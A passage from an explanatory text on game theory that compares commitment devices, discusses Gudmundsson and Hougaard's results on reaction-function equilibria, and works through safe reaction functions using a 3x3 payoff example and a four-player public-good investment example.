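| **Repeated, mixed strategies** | Mixed minmax | (0, 0) | Region up to (3, 3) |
| **One round, programs** | Mixed minmax | (0, 0) | Region up to (3, 3) |
| **One round, reaction functions** | Pure maxmin | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | (1, 1) and (3, 3) |

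Reaction functions give only single cells because they don't involve randomising or taking turns.

With more players, the floor can disappear. Gudmundsson and Hougaard prove that every outcome is an equilibrium outcome if there are at least four players, or three with at least three actions each. The players can choose their reactions so that no deviation leads to a consistent outcome other than the original one. The proof assumes that players prefer any outcome to commitments that don't fit together. That may be reasonable if the alternative is no deal at all, but then the punishment is the failure to agree, which doesn't depend on the payoffs in the matrix. Gudmundsson and Hougaard call the construction "highly artificial".

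They therefore also look at safe reaction functions, which never leave their owner with less than the pure maxmin, whatever the others do. Matching is safe in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, and it supports the best joint outcome in both. But a player known to play safe can be easy to exploit. In one of their examples, which is symmetric, the payoffs are:

| Row player's payoff | x | y | z |
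|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **y** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **z** | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The pure maxmin is 1. The only safe reaction to z is x, so a player who commits to z against a safe opponent gets 3. No outcome gives 3 to both players, so at least one of them would always want to switch to z, and the game has no equilibrium in safe reaction functions.

Safe commitments work better when players invest in a public good that benefits everyone but costs each investor more than they get back. Each player can commit to investing the average of what the others invest, rounded down. If all players do this, they can all invest the maximum. Suppose there are four players, the maximum is 10 units, and one of them refuses to invest. The other three must then lower their investments from 10 to 6, 4, 2, 1 and finally 0, the only level consistent with their commitments, so the player who refused gets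 no public good.
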